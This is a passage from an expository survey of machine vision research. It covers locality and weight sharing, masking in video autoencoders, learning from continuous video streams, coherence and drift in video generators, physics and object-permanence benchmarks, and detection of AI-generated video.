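Shuffling the pixels barely affects the fully connected network because each pixel has its own weights, so the network can learn the same weights for a pixel wherever it is moved. The convolutional network was 30 points ahead on the original photographs but fell two points behind once they were shuffled. With filters that covered more widely spaced pixels, it recovered a little of the loss and reached 62% on the shuffled photographs.

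Nguyen and colleagues shuffled pixels before dividing ImageNet photographs into patches for a transformer. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.5% when they swapped 40% of the pixel pairs, to 77.5% when they swapped 80%, and to 57.6% when they swapped nearly all of them. The large final drop makes sense because after 80% of the swaps each patch still has about 52 of its 256 pixels in the right place, enough for a coarse picture, but after the last swaps it has less than one on average.

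Removing the position embeddings reduced accuracy much less, to 81.2%, even though the network then received the patches as an unordered collection. The arrangement of pixels within patches seems to matter far more for recognising what is in a photograph than the arrangement of the patches.

### One token per pixel

Nguyen and colleagues also removed locality completely by making every pixel a token and learning the position embeddings from scratch. Such a network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels the same way in every image would make no difference. On low-resolution images it did slightly better than networks with 2 by 2 patches. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.9% for the largest model on ImageNet, and from 83.7% to 86.4% for a small model on CIFAR-100, a collection of only 60,000 tiny photographs.

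A transformer can do without locality, yet shuffling does a lot of damage. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that shuffling also undermines weight sharing. In an intact image, weights that detect a vertical edge in one patch can detect it in any other. After shuffling, each patch contains pixels from a different set of scattered places, so the same weights detect something different in each patch. With one token per pixel, the weights still have the same function everywhere.

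In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced the patch size step by step on full-size ImageNet photographs.

| Patch width in pixels | Tokens per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 82.6% |
| 8 | 784 | 83.9% |
| 4 | 3,136 | 84.3% |
| 2 | 12,544 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 50,176 | 84.6% |

Using 256 times as many tokens added two percentage points, mostly from the first increase. We would expect this if neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another. Smaller patches also give the network more computation per image, so the gain may not come from removing locality. Comparing every pair of 50,176 tokens would take 2.5 billion comparisons per layer, so the team used a network that reads the tokens in sequence. Pixels side by side in the image stay side by side in that sequence, which preserves some locality.

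These experiments suggest that locality mainly saves computation, at least with training sets of this size. The evidence that networks don't need weight sharing is much weaker.

### Hiding most of a video

The repetition that lets a video encoder skip unchanged blocks can make a training task too easy. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in patches hidden during training. If an object is hidden in one frame but visible in the next, the network can copy it without learning anything about objects. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) called this information leakage.

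To estimate how much leaks, suppose a scene is completely still for eight time steps and the program hides a random fraction m of all the patches. The chance that a given part of the scene is visible at least once is 1 − m⁸. The chance that a hidden patch's content is visible one step earlier or later is 1 − m².

| Share hidden | Visible in a single image | Visible at some point in a still scene | Visible one step away |
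|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 75% | 25% | 90% | 44% |
| 90% | 10% | 57% | 19% |
| 95% | 5% | 34% | 10% |

Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*, found that hiding 90% of the patches worked best for video, compared with 75% for images and 15% for text in earlier work. They attribute the differences to redundancy, and a calculation gives this some support. To keep 75% of a still scene hidden across all eight time steps, a program would have to hide 96.5% of the patches, because 0.965⁸ is about 0.75. If the frames had nothing in common, hiding 75% would be enough. The best value for real video falls between the two, as expected when some things move and others don't.

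Heavy masking also saves computation, because the encoder processes only the visible patches. With 90% of the patches masked, Feichtenhofer and colleagues needed 7.7 times less computation and trained 4.1 times faster. Loading the videos took up much of the remaining time.

The pattern of hidden patches matters too. Tube masking hides the same locations in every frame, so the hidden parts of a still scene never appear. With 90% of patches hidden, only 10% of such a scene is ever visible, compared with 57% under random masking. The table shows how accurately networks recognised actions after training with each pattern. The first column is for clips of hands handling objects, and the others are for Kinetics, a collection of internet videos of human actions.

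| Pattern | Hands, Tong and colleagues | Kinetics, Tong and colleagues | Kinetics, Feichtenhofer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches, 90% | 68.3 | 79.5 | 84.4 |
| Tubes, 90% | 69.6 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Tubes, 75% | 68.0 | 79.8 | – |
| Whole frames, 87.5% | 61.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |

Research teams disagree about whether tubes are better than random patches. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) reported an advantage of about 1% for tubes. Tubes block copying only where nothing moves, and *Bootstrap Masked Visual Modeling via Hard Patches Mining* (2023) notes that using them implicitly assumes almost no motion between adjacent frames. If a ball rolls from a hidden location into a visible one, the network can still copy it from there. The differences are small, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues used a larger network, so there may be no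 single best choice.

Hiding whole frames was clearly worse in both studies. With seven eighths of the clip missing, the network has to reconstruct everything before and after a single moment, and Feichtenhofer and colleagues think this is too hard.

### Strong assumptions and more data

Masking can also express an assumption about what doesn't matter. As part of their case for Temporal Difference in Vision, Daithankar and colleagues tested this by training networks to represent a partly hidden photograph much like the full one. Hiding 50% of the photograph assumes that a lot of detail is irrelevant, while hiding 10% makes a weaker assumption.

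Models were trained on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet and tested by classifying photographs by their nearest neighbours. With 0.1% of the data, about 1,300 photographs, 50% masking beat 30% masking by more than 12 points. With all 1.28 million, 30% masking was ahead. Masking 10% also caught up as the data grew, but it was never the best.

A strong assumption can help when data is scarce and hurt when it is plentiful. Suppose a quantity's true value is 0.1. A learner that assumes it is zero has a squared error of 0.01 however much data it receives. A learner that averages n measurements, each with a noise variance of 1, has an expected squared error of 1/n. The first learner does better with fewer than 100 measurements and worse with more. Convolution is a fixed assumption of this kind, because no amount of data can restore the connections it leaves out. A penalty on change is softer,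 because strong enough evidence can outweigh it.

The masking experiment is modest evidence for a general rule about scale. It tested only three strengths, and the best one changed only from 50% to 30%. Every network also trained on random crops, which builds in a strong assumption of its own. Video models mask 90% of their input to prevent copying between neighbouring frames, and collecting more video doesn't make those frames less alike, so the result doesn't imply that these models should mask less as their training sets grow.

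### What a run of frames is worth

Repetition also reduces how much a learner gains from each new frame. Suppose it estimates a scene's average brightness from n frames, and the correlation between frames k steps apart is ρ to the power k. For a long run, the variance of the estimate is larger than it would be for independent frames by a factor of

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The frames are therefore worth only this many independent ones:

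n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With 1,000 frames and a correlation of 0.99 between successive frames, the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.01/1.99, or about 5. Keeping only every 16th frame leaves about 62, with a correlation of 0.85 between successive ones. Their effective sample size is also about 5, so the other 94% of the frames add almost nothing to the estimate's precision.

The same problem affects training. For each batch of examples, a network computes a gradient, the direction in weight space that increases the loss fastest, and moves its weights the opposite way. This works well if each batch is a fair sample of the data. But a batch of successive frames from a kitchen adjusts the network to that kitchen, and so does the next batch.

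The usual solution is shuffling, in which the program cuts videos into short clips and fills each batch with clips from many different videos. This requires storing all the video, which may be impossible for a robot or undesirable for privacy reasons. Replay needs less storage because the program keeps only a sample of past frames and mixes some of them into each new batch.

### Removing the repeated part of the gradient

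In *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025) found that successive gradients could be almost identical when a network was trained on a video in order. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), which applies their method to reinforcement learning, explains that standard training procedures then step too far in the gradients' shared direction, and the network overfits to recent experience.

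Their remedy keeps a running average c of recent gradients and removes the part of each new gradient g that points the same way:

c_t = 0.9 c_{t−1} + 0.1 g_t

u_t = g_t − [(g_t · c_{t−1}) / (c_{t−1} · c_{t−1})] c_{t−1}

The network then uses u instead of g. If the average c is (10, 0) and the new gradient g is (10, 1), then u is (0, 1), which keeps only the new part. If the batches are unrelated, g and c are nearly perpendicular, so u is close to g. A drawback is that the method also removes a repeated direction that would be useful for every video.

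Han and colleagues tested this on a video of a walk through Venice, starting with an ImageNet-pretrained network that had a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 74.4%. Ordinary training on the video in order reduced accuracy to 1.8%, while training with orthogonal gradients reduced it only to 51.8%.

The gains were smaller for VideoMAE trained from scratch on the clips of hands. A probe on the frozen network recognised 54.9% of actions after shuffled training and 46.1% after training on the clips in order. Orthogonal gradients raised the in-order result to 48.0%. With a simpler probe, orthogonal gradients also added two points after shuffled training. Han and colleagues suggest that this gain arises because even shuffled batches are somewhat correlated, but the method may also help for reasons unrelated to video order.

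### Learning from one continuous stream

When a model trains on a stream, frames within a batch resemble each other, and so do successive batches. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) separated these two kinds of repetition using a 12-hour video of a walk through London. They trained masked autoencoders on batches taken from a window that slid through the video one frame at a time. In another version, they shuffled the frames once before sliding the window over them. Successive batches still overlapped almost completely, but each batch contained varied scenes.

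The table shows results for the larger of two networks. A similarity of 1 means identical, and the last two columns give scores for labelling the pixels of photographs after further training.

| Training order | Similarity within a batch | Similarity between batches | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 0.171 | 0.738 | 67.8 | 32.9 |
| Shuffled once, then in sequence | 0.171 | 0.999 | 68.8 | 32.3 |
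| Original order | 0.665 | 1.000 | 58.2 | 26.2 |

In this test, near-duplicates within a batch therefore caused the loss, while similarity between batches did almost no harm. Han and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They filled each batch with clips from different videos, then filled the following batch with the next clip from each of those videos. On the clips of hands, this gave 30.3%, much worse than the 46.1% from going through the videos one after another.

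The difference may partly come from how the teams tested their networks. Han and colleagues froze theirs, while Martinović and colleagues mostly trained theirs further on each task, which can hide weaknesses. After further training on ImageNet, their smaller network reached about 77% accuracy whether it had first seen the frames in order or in random batches. With the network frozen, accuracy was 33.4% for ordered frames and 40.0% for random batches.

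Martinović and colleagues found that when masked autoencoders were trained on a stream, successive gradients pointed in slightly opposite directions on average. This may be because a step can overshoot the best weights for one batch, so the next, nearly identical batch pushes them back. Orthogonal gradients lowered the smaller network's Cityscapes score from 61.3 to 58.3 but raised the larger one's from 58.2 to 60.6. Gradients that point in similar directions are a problem for some methods, but training on video in order doesn't always produce them.

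Contrastive learning did especially badly on the stream. A contrastive network trained on the stream and then on ImageNet reached 68.7%, while a network trained only on ImageNet reached 71.9%. The contrastive loss pushes unmatched frames apart, but on a stream many of those frames show the same street. A method with replay also did worse than the plain masked autoencoder, even though seven eighths of each batch came from memory. That method used a contrastive loss too, so this isn't a fair test of replay.

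Martinović and colleagues' method, StreamMAE, keeps the reconstruction task but makes each batch more varied. It randomly changes colours, skips three quarters of the frames in each window and often crops to the part of the picture that has changed most since the previous frame. It also randomly bypasses parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. With these changes, the larger network scored 69.0 on Cityscapes and 32.7 on ADE20K, about the same as with random batches. The comparison slightly favours the stream, because the network trained on random batches didn't get the colour changes or the other additions, which might have helped it as well.

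Training settings that work for one streaming method may not work for another. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023) found that momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, made results worse. With momentum adjusted and the weights updated at a suitable pace, its networks performed as well as networks trained on shuffled data one example at a time. Martinović and colleagues, who used batches of hundreds of frames, found that turning momentum off lowered their Cityscapes score from 69.0 to 67.1.

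Raising StreamMAE's frame rate from 3.75 to 15 frames per second gave the network about four times as many updates but lowered its Cityscapes score to 65.2. As in the brightness example, the extra frames add little, and a batch of the same size covers a shorter stretch of the walk. Training on the 12-hour video four times raised the score to 71.7, while training on 50 hours of mostly new video raised it to 73.8.

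With 95 hours, the score was 74.0, close to the 75.2 of a masked autoencoder trained for the same length of time on shuffled ImageNet photographs. The gap was wider on ADE20K (36.5 versus 39.8), perhaps because ADE20K includes many indoor scenes and the videos mostly show streets.

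## Coherence in generated video and its limits

The repetition that makes extra frames nearly useless for training also reduces the computation needed to generate video. Most current generators produce a clip in compressed form, which a decoder then turns into frames. According to *SPADE* (2026), the open models HunyuanVideo and Wan compress height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4. An 81-frame clip of 832 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 21 × 60 × 104 positions, each holding a short list of numbers. Each position describes a patch of 8 by 8 pixels over four frames, except that positions for the first frame cover only that frame. The decoder fills in each group of four frames together, which makes flicker between them less likely.

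Attention keeps more distant frames consistent. If the model groups the grid positions in squares of 2 by 2, the clip becomes 32,760 tokens, or 1,560 for each of the 21 time steps. According to *DFSAttn* (2026), leading models use attention across the whole clip (full 3D attention). For this clip, that takes about 1.07 billion comparisons per layer. *Hierarchical Curriculum Learning for Surgical Video Generation* (2026) uses a design from the open model Open-Sora that needs less computation, in which tokens attend to their own frame and then to other frames. If the second step compares only tokens at the same location, the total falls to about 52 million. But if a ball moves to a different location in the next frame, information about it needs both steps to get there. *MemLearner* (2026) reports that attending to space and time jointly gives more coherent video.

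### Generating one clip

Suppose a user gives a video generator a photograph of a ball at the edge of a table and the prompt "the ball rolls off". One network converts the prompt into numbers, and another compresses the photograph. The program fills a grid with random noise, and a transformer gradually turns the noise into a clip that fits the photograph and the prompt.

The transformer learns to do this from real clips mixed with noise:

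x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Here x₀ is the clean clip, ε is the noise, and t is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives x_t and learns to estimate the velocity, ε − x₀, which points from the clean clip towards the noise. To generate a clip, the program starts at t = 1 and steps repeatedly in the opposite direction. If one number in the clean clip is 2 and its starting noise is −1, the velocity is −3. Four steps of 0.25 in t take the number from −1 to −0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 2.

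In practice there is no clean clip yet, so the early estimates are averages of possible outcomes, as in Fiquet and Simoncelli's frame predictor. Unlike that predictor, this model denoises all the frames together, and the frames attend to one another. A faint ball just below the table in one frame makes a ball lower down more likely in the next, and the frames converge on a single fall.

The starting noise can also encourage coherence. If it is independent in every frame, attention has to do all the work of bringing the frames into agreement. A program can instead give frame i the noise

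ε_i = √ρ s + √(1 − ρ) n_i

where s is the same for every frame and n_i is new. The noise in any two frames then has a correlation of ρ. This suits a fixed background, but if ρ were 1, every frame would start out identical and the network would have to create all the motion itself.

### Why long videos drift

Doubling the length of a clip quadruples the comparisons in full attention, so long videos need a different approach. *VIGOR* (2026) describes causal models, which generate a few frames at a time and store information about earlier frames for attention to use. Each new chunk therefore depends on the model's own earlier output.

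The standard way to train such a model, which *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) calls teacher forcing, gives it real earlier frames. When it generates a video, the earlier frames are its own and slightly wrong. Suppose each chunk adds a colour error of 1 unit and passes on a multiple a of the error it inherits:

e_{k+1} = a e_k + 1

After 20 chunks, the error is about 9 if a is 0.9, 20 if a is 1, and 57 if a is 1.1. A model trained only on perfect frames has had no practice correcting errors, so nothing in its training keeps a below 1.

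One remedy, Diffusion Forcing, adds noise to the real earlier frames during training, so the model learns not to rely on them completely. But random noise doesn't look much like the model's own errors, such as a slow drift towards orange. Self Forcing therefore trains the model on its own output. As *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains, the model generates a chunk, stores it, generates the next chunk from it and so on. No recording shows the correct continuation of an invented scene, so the training objective compares the overall distribution of the generated videos with that of an existing model.

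To save memory, Self Forcing treats the stored chunks as fixed when it adjusts the weights. An error in the third chunk can therefore train the model to correct flaws carried over from earlier chunks, but not to generate a first chunk that leads to fewer errors later. This may be one reason training on the model's own output doesn't fully solve the problem. *Trajectory Forcing* notes that colour shifts and blur can persist even when training and generation use the same kind of history.

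Long videos also require memory. Many generators attend only to a sliding window of recent frames. If the camera turns away from a red kettle for longer than the window lasts, the model has to generate that part of the scene with no record of the kettle when the camera turns back. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) suggests that this loss of information is a major reason the standard generators it tested failed a simple task. *MemLearner* keeps earlier frames in a separate memory and trains the model to retrieve what it needs. That should work for a kettle, which stays where it was, but if a ball rolled out of view, the model also has to predict where it went.

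### Smooth motion and correct motion

A real falling ball speeds up, covering 1, 4 and 9 units of distance after 1, 2 and 3 units of time. A ball that fell at a constant speed would move more steadily, so a model can't learn how things fall from coherence alone.

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured such relationships in 1,280 clips from eight generators. They chose quantities that can be measured without knowing the scale of the picture. For instance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whether measured in metres or pixels. A separate model scored each clip for consistency, including whether objects persisted and moved continuously. Consistency made up 15% of the total score and physics 85%, but the physics score counted only if the clip scored at least 80 out of 100 for consistency.

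The best generator, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.8 out of 100 and the worst 18.8. Results varied enormously between tasks:

| Task | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels in connected vessels | 93.1 | 99.0 |
| Charged spheres pushing apart | 10.9 | 98.3 |
| Reflection of light | 0 | 96.2 |
| Free fall | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| Collision between equal masses | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 0 | 15.0 |

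The difference between coherence and physical accuracy is clearest in free fall. Every clip passed the consistency check, yet the average score was 26.6. Consistency accounts for 12 to 15 of those points, so the physics score was only about 14 to 17 out of 100. Measurement error probably isn't the main reason for the low score, because artificial clips that obeyed the laws averaged 97.5 for physics across all the tasks. However, those clips were simple animations and easier to measure. The physics scores matched a person's ranking of two clips only 52% of the time, while people agreed with each other 57% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

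An earlier test, Physics-IQ, compares generated clips with real recordings of 66 experiments, each filmed from three angles. The generator receives the start of a recording, and its score depends on how closely the next five seconds match the real ones in where, when and how much movement occurs, and in pixel values. The experimenters performed each experiment twice, and the difference between the two takes sets the maximum expected score, since a model can't be expected to predict an experiment better than a repeat of it does.

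*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's largest Cosmos 3 model scored 43.8 when it started from one frame and 59.7 when it started from a three-second clip. Some of that gain probably comes from the information the clip contains about the objects' velocities. Generating several continuations and keeping the one that another world model rated highest raised the single-frame score by 5.1 points and the clip score by 3.7.

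These figures use the original scoring, which has problems. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test clips and irrelevant changes in 59 of the recordings. With better prompts, cleaner recordings and a revised score, the top-ranked of six generators fell to third. Clearer prompts helped Sora 2 the most, largely by stopping it from moving the camera. A low score can therefore come from a misunderstood prompt as well as from errors in physics.

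### What models keep of a hidden object

By five months of age, infants expect hidden objects to persist. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether V-JEPA 2, a large JEPA trained on video, also predicts that hidden objects persist. They made pairs of clips in which a ball moved along a row, then kept moving in one clip and vanished in the other. They hid the row from the moment the clips diverged, had the model predict the hidden row's representation, and checked which clip the prediction was closer to.

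In the middle-sized version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction favoured the ball in 92% of scenes when the row was first hidden and in none about a quarter of a second later. For a ball that had stopped, the average was 41%, although copying the last visible frame would have given 97% or more. When a box closed over the ball and moved off, a probe could still tell what was inside from the encoder's representation of the visible box for at least 3.5 seconds. The same probe found the ball in only 2% of the model's predictions half a second after the box closed, so the encoder was not the source of the failure.

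V-JEPA 2 was trained with tube masking, which may explain this, because the predictor could often fill a gap from its surroundings at that instant without using the past. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, as in the original training, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the smaller and larger ones still lost it almost at once.

Cosmos-Predict1, an earlier NVIDIA model that generates video by predicting the next piece, had a similar weakness. It predicted that a ball would be in a stationary box after two seconds in 87% of scenes, but in only 23% if the box had moved. The model seems to predict that objects will stay where they were, which is often enough in ordinary video, but not that a container will carry its contents along.

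After only 3,000 extra training steps on simulated balls and boxes, V-JEPA 2 predicted the ball in every scene, up from 5% or less for a moving box. The test scenes came from the same simulator, but the figure was still 85% to 97% on backgrounds from real video. Continuing the original kind of training on real video also helped, and the smallest version then kept predicting a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds.

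### When a better score means less than it seems

IntPhys is a widely used test of permanence, continuity and solidity. It pairs a possible clip with an impossible one. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) lists the violations, such as an object that reappears in the wrong place, jumps across a gap or passes through another object. A model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible clip. Xie and Alanwar gave the middle-sized V-JEPA 2 several kinds of extra training on simulated scenes, and nearly all of them raised its score by a similar amount:

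| Extra training | IntPhys accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Balls hidden in boxes | 93.3% |
| Moving objects, no boxes | 94.3% |
| Objects that never move | 93.8% |
| Objects that jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% |

In the last kind of training, objects don't persist in any useful sense, yet accuracy still rose by 4.5 points. The ranking also changed with the scoring rule. A higher IntPhys score therefore isn't good evidence that a model has learned object permanence. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes the newer IntPhys 2, which also tests whether objects keep their properties and is designed to rule out more of these superficial cues.

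Xie and Alanwar also found that a model had learned a familiar case instead of the rule behind it. They trained a predictor on videos of real hands that closed and reopened, either with a coin inside or with no coin ever shown. The model then predicted a coin in every test clip in which someone had removed the coin before the hand closed. It had learned that a hand seen with a coin will show a coin again. Adding clips of removed coins and training the encoder as well fixed the mistake, even for people who weren't in the training videos, although that test had only four clips. However, these changes also reduced IntPhys accuracy to about 29%, well below chance.

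Bingyi Kang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in generators trained on simulated moving objects. The generators were accurate in situations like those in training, but in unfamiliar ones they imitated the closest training example instead of following the law of motion. They tended to match examples by colour first, then size, then speed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that generators capture regularities that usually go along with physics, but that they don't enforce its laws.

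Two results make it hard to argue that learning from video can only produce imitation. *Causal Physics Steering* reports that a probe on VideoMAE's representations could distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips, and that removing two or three directions from the representations reduced the probe's accuracy nearly to chance. The representations therefore contain some information about plausibility, although the probe needed labelled examples to find it. Xie and Alanwar's extra training on real video also taught two of three models to extend a hidden ball's motion instead of freezing it in place. Neither result yet shows a model applying a law far outside the conditions it trained on.

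### Detecting generated video by its path

If generators don't fully reproduce how the world changes, their clips may follow different paths through a vision model's representation than real clips do. In *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*, Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) took 24 frames from two seconds of video, encoded each with DINOv2 and measured the angle between successive steps from one encoded frame to the next. Generated clips turned more sharply than real ones, by 45 degrees on average.

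Their most careful test used Physics-IQ, where the real and generated clips start from the same frame. Picking the clip with the more crooked path correctly identified the fake 99.0% of the time for Sora, 97.5% for Pika and 94.9% for Runway. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model given the same pairs, was right 55.6%, 80.5% and 74.8% of the time, respectively. Differences in subject or lighting can't explain the result, but differences in camera movement might, given what Rädsch and colleagues later found with Sora 2.

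The real clips had straighter paths on average, but their angles varied more. Internò and colleagues suggest that natural video changes little most of the time and occasionally takes a sharp turn, much like the heavy-tailed changes measured in film. But the result depends strongly on the encoder. Models based on early human vision straightened both kinds of video, although the real clips' paths were slightly more curved than those of the generated clips.

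Straightness doesn't measure physical plausibility either. Playing a clip backwards reverses each step and the order of the steps, which leaves the angles between them unchanged, so this detector rates a ball falling upwards as no less natural than one falling down.

Later tests of the method on new generators gave conflicting results. Internò and colleagues trained a small classifier on the angles and step sizes, and it was 83.2% accurate on Veo 3, which wasn't in its training data. In *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) retrained the detector on several generators at a time and got 89% accuracy on others. Huangsen Cao and colleagues trained it on Open-Sora alone to compare it with their own detector, *TRACE* (unrelated to the identifiability paper of the same name mentioned earlier). They report the chance that a detector scores a random generated clip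 as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The straightness detector averaged 58% on open generators and 40% on commercial ones.

The detector scored 15% on one set of VideoCrafter clips, so reversing its answers would have given 85%. Those clips therefore differed from real video, but in the opposite way from Open-Sora's. *EA-Swin* (2026) also found that generated clips followed smoother paths than real ones in V-JEPA 2's representation, although it judged this from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort paths. Generators therefore don't all seem to produce videos whose paths are too crooked.

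Some of the difference may also come from how researchers collect the clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues warn that generated clips in these collections often contain less movement, so a detector can learn to pick up on that instead of on how the clips were made. They tested their own detector, which uses the motion vectors in compressed video, on real and generated clips with similar amounts of movement, and it still worked for the generators it could detect.

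*TRACE* instead adds a little noise to each frame and passes the result to Wan 2.2, whose velocity estimates tend to be smaller for real video. After training on Open-Sora alone, it reached 98% on open generators and 95% on commercial ones, compared with 58% and 40% for straightness on the same measure. Real and generated video therefore still differ statistically, but straightness captures only part of the difference. A developer could also train a generator to produce straighter paths without improving its physics.
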